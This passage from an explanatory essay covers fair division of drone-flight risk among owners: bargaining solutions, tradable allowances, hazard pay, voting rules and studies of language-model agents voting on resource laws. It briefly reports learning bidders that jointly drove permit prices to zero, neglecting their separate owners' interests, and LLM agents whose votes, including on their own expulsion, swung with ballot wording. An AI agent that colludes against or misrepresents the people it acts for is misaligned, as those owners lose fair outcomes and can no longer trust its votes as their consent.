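A planner who wants to share equally also has to decide whether to share the flights made or the flights spared. The drones could make 10 flights and the team needs 6, so it can spare them 4. Dividing the spared flights by equal awards gives A 1.5, B 1.5 and C 1, which leaves them flying 4.5, 1.5 and 0 times, the same result as dividing the needed flights by equal losses. Thomson calls such rules dual, meaning that one divides what is available the way the other divides what is missing. The proportional and Talmud rules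 are their own duals, so each gives the same answer whether the planner divides the flights made or the flights spared. That is a good reason to use one of them if the owners can't agree whether flying is a privilege or a chore.

### What each side gets without an agreement

Claims rules ignore what would happen if the owners failed to agree, whereas theories of bargaining start from it. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proposed an alternative to the Nash product, which multiplies the parties' gains. Let u_i be what owner i gets, f_i the fallback if talks fail, and m_i the most that owner i could get from any agreement the others would accept. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution makes the fraction

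$$\frac{u_i-f_i}{m_i-f_i}$$

the same for everyone, and as large as possible.

If nobody can fly without an agreement, the fallbacks are zero. The owners could earn at most 30, 9 and 1, and the budget covers 60% of each, so the solution matches the proportional rule. Maximizing the Nash product gives 2.5, 2.5 and 1, the same as equal awards.

If A's owner could make 2 flights without a deal, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution would become 4, 1.5 and 0.5, and the Nash product would give 3.5, 1.5 and 1. A gains under both, although its drone and orders haven't changed. This makes sense as a prediction, since nobody accepts a deal that is worse than walking away. It is weaker as an account of fairness, because an owner who has a poor fallback gets less of the benefit and more of the danger. Software engineers may make this choice without noticing. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026)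 points out that a designer has to specify each agent's fallback but usually leaves it implicit.

Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution also protects a party whose options improve. Suppose that two owners can mix plans that pay them 100 and 0, 75 and 75, or 0 and 100, and that each gets nothing if they disagree. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions both choose 75 and 75. Then someone finds a plan that pays 100 and 70. Whatever the first owner gets, the second can now get at least as much as before. Yet the Nash solution selects the new plan, which cuts the second owner's pay from 75 to 70. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives both about 77.

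With three or more parties, this advantage comes with a drawback. Suppose that two parties compete, so that each can get only half of its maximum on average, while a third could have its full maximum without taking anything from the others. Equal fractions would limit the third party to half as well. *Implementing the Lexicographic Maxmin Bargaining Solution* (Goel and Krishnaswamy, 2018) gives an example of this. The usual solution is to go on to raise the third party's fraction. When the fallbacks are zero, this is the max-min rule from the calculations of the price of fairness.

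Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026), in *Maximin Relative Improvement*, applied the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution to groups of people who share one prediction model. They predicted the incomes of white and non-white workers in North Dakota from age, with a simple average as the fallback. Another method, which minimizes the largest absolute shortfall between a group's result and that of the group's own best model, achieved 82% of the possible improvement for non-white workers but left white workers worse off than the fallback by 74% of their possible improvement. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution achieved 57% of the possible improvement for both groups.

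A program calculated what reasonable bargainers might accept, and the researchers chose the fallback, so the workers themselves didn't bargain. If agents make real offers in turn, patience also affects the outcome. A drone with a nearly empty battery, for example, would be less able to hold out for a better deal.

### Equal allowances that owners can sell

Owners don't have to agree on a division if they can trade. Ju and Moreno-Ternero (2014), in *Fair allocation of disputed properties*, study two-step procedures in which a rule turns claims into property rights and the owners then exchange those rights. The simplest first step gives each drone's owner 2 of the budget's 6 units.

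Without trade, A and B fly twice each, and C flies once because it has only one order. Another allowance is worth 5 to A's owner, 3 to B's, and at most 1 to C's. At a price of 4, A's owner buys all four of the others' allowances, and A flies six times.

| Starting allowances (A-B-C) | Flights | A's owner gets | B's owner gets | C's owner gets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2-2-2, no trade | 2-2-1 | 10 | 6 | 1 |
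| 2-2-2, trade at a price of 4 | 6-0-0 | 14 | 8 | 8 |
| 6-0-0 | 6-0-0 | 30 | 0 | 0 |

The last two rows have the same flights and the same total of 30. They differ in who owned the permitted risk at the start, which can't be determined from the price. In Ono and Williams's market for risk, nobody owned any of the permitted risk at the start, so nobody was paid for it.

Hal Varian showed in 1974 that when people start with equal shares and trade at market prices, nobody ends up preferring another person's bundle to their own. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin made this condition, the "envy test", part of a theory of justice in 1981, imagining shipwreck survivors who bid for an island's resources with equal numbers of clamshells. The trade at a price of 4 passes the test, because B's owner could use only three of A's six allowances, earning 9, and would have had to pay 16 for the four extra. The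 division in the last row fails it, because B's owner would gladly swap with A's.

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose in *Virtual Agent Economies* that AI agents acting for different people could bid for shared computing power, data and priority with equal amounts of a special currency. They don't test the idea, and they raise two objections to it. A more capable agent may bid more cleverly, so equal budgets don't guarantee equal bargaining power, and people without an agent in the market have no say.

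Trade can compensate owners only if each owner's agent looks after that owner's account. In an example from *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning* (2024), two refineries bid for 15,000 pollution permits, and in a version worked out by hand they pay $11.2 million. When two learning programs did the bidding and maximized their shared profit, they drove the average price to zero. A team with a single reward would also have no reason to compensate its members, since a payment from one member to another leaves the total unchanged. The rules of exchange matter too. *Artificial Institutions* (2026) reports that agents built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, produced different overall results under different rules, although the agents and payoffs were the same.

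### Does payment or consent justify unequal risk?

In the trade above, A's owner ends up with all the risk but has little reason to complain, having chosen to buy it. Each extra flight brings in 5 and uses an allowance that cost 4, leaving a gain of 1. An owner who wanted more than 1 for taking on a unit of risk wouldn't have bought the allowance at that price.

Hazard pay is a harder case. Suppose each owner owes the team two dangerous flights and may pay another owner to take them on. The drones are identical, but A's and B's owners are rich and would pay 20 to avoid a flight, while C's owner is behind on the rent and will accept 3 to make one, so C makes all six flights. All three owners have consented, and all prefer this result to each drone flying twice.

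Adam Smith argued in 1776 that wages tend to make up for unpleasant work, and economists have since used the extra pay in dangerous jobs to estimate how much workers value their safety. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson objects that many people take such jobs because they have families to support, so the wage reflects what they need as much as how they value the risk. In the example, C's owner accepts 3 because of the rent, though a crash would hurt that owner at least as much as it would hurt the others.

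The best defence of the trade is that banning it would leave C's owner poorer and still with two flights to make. This is a strong argument against a simple ban, but a less persuasive defence of the price, because the same rich owners could pay 15 per flight and still be better off. A minimum price would help C's owner if the others still bought.

Members could instead each receive an equal supply of tokens that they can spend on avoiding dangerous shifts but can't exchange for money. Outside wealth then has no influence, and a member who spends tokens to avoid one shift has fewer left for the next. But C's owner can no longer use the system to pay the rent. Tomašev and colleagues discuss a separate currency for agents mainly as a way to stop a crash in the agents' market from spreading to the ordinary economy. They expect people to want some exchange between the two.

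The owners' consent to a trade also doesn't cover bystanders. When A buys four more allowances, the people under its route face six flights instead of two, and nobody has asked or paid them. The team could instead give the allowances to those residents, so that A's owner would have to buy from them. But a street of fifty households might include one that refuses at any price, and a majority vote to sell would impose the risk on that household without its consent. Payment works well for wrecked drones, which money can replace, when the owners have similar means, but it is a poor justification for endangering bystanders.

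### Voting on the rule

The owners could vote on the four claims rules. If they want to fly, B's and C's owners both get most from equal awards, so it beats every other rule by two votes to one. If flying is a burden, the same two owners vote against equal awards, and equal losses and the Talmud rule tie for first. Owners who know their claims are in effect voting on the division, and the majority wins at A's expense in both cases. The vote would be more about the rule itself if the owners held it before the orders arrived and applied the result to many shifts in which any of them might have the largest claim.

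Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, make the general case for choosing voting methods deliberately. Their paper is about chatbots, which developers train partly on people's judgments of sample answers. When those people disagree, the training has to combine their views. The paper argues that developers should decide openly whose views to collect and how to combine them.

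Several of their points also apply to safety budgets. Suppose three owners want the pooled budget to be 3, 6 and 9 respectively. If the team adopts the average request, the third owner can ask for 18 and get exactly 9. If it adopts the middle request, the budget stays at 6 and the third owner gains nothing by exaggerating. Giving each registered drone a vote would encourage companies to register more drones. If thousands of residents live under the routes, the team could consult a representative sample, chosen like a citizens' assembly.

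A designer may also be holding a vote without realizing it. A program might learn a score for each plan from people's choices between pairs of plans. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) shows that, with enough data and a flexible enough model, the standard method ranks options by how often people prefer them to a randomly drawn alternative. This is the Borda count, an 18th-century voting rule. It favours compromises that few people strongly oppose, but near-copies of an option can distort the result. Suppose three of five owners prefer 4-2-0 to 2-2-2, so 4-2-0 wins. The software then adds a second version of 2-2-2, with the flights in a less convenient order, which everyone likes slightly less than the first. With 2 points for a first place and 1 for a second, the original 2-2-2 now wins by 7 points to 6, although no owner has changed their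 mind.

### What AI agents have voted for

Researchers have tested voting in teams of language-model agents, mostly in games about sharing a natural resource. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025), the agents propose and vote on norms for the group. In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026), Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues had agents elect leaders based on the candidates' plans for a shared resource. Elected leadership increased the groups' welfare score by 55% and their survival time by 129%. Each agent still chose its own harvest in private, so the votes didn't force any agent to make a sacrifice.

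In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) made the votes binding. Five agents fished a shared lake, and each needed 7 units of fish per round. They wrote laws as short programs, previewed each law's effects, and passed laws by majority vote. A law could limit catches, share out savings or expel a member. When fish were plentiful, self-government raised the share of groups that finished without starvation from 52.5% to 75%, though this could be chance given the number of comparisons. When the lake couldn't feed all five, the share was only 2.5%.

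The agents often proposed expelling members but rarely agreed to it. Laws whose preview named the members to be expelled made up 17% of proposals, and 1.6% of those laws passed. Rehm then took a conservation law that one group had passed, which included a conditional expulsion clause, and changed when the clause took effect. Only 8% of votes were in favour when the expulsion was immediate, so that the preview named the agent that would go, compared with 55% when it would come in a later crisis, so that the preview named nobody. Two thirds of the voters mentioned the expulsion in their reasons, so most of them had noticed it.

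The wording around the ballot affected votes even more. In the worst shortage, agents accepted their own expulsion 91% of the time after a note about duty to the community, and 2.5% of the time after a note about self-interest. The eight models were mostly small or old, and each of these tests used a single law, so the exact figures may not carry over to other systems. But if a note can change an agent's vote this much, the vote is poor evidence that its owner would consent. If the drones' owners delegate their votes, they should at least see a ballot that lists the risk to each drone under every option.

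A common fund did more than voting rules to resolve the conflict. When Rehm gave each group a fund of 100 units, the share of groups that finished without starvation rose from 2.5% to 27.5%, and ten of the eleven successful groups kept all five members. When one agent could enact laws alone, the share was 15%. A similar fund could pay to replace any drone that crashed. A's owner would then have much less to lose from making most of the flights, but the people under A's route would be no safer.
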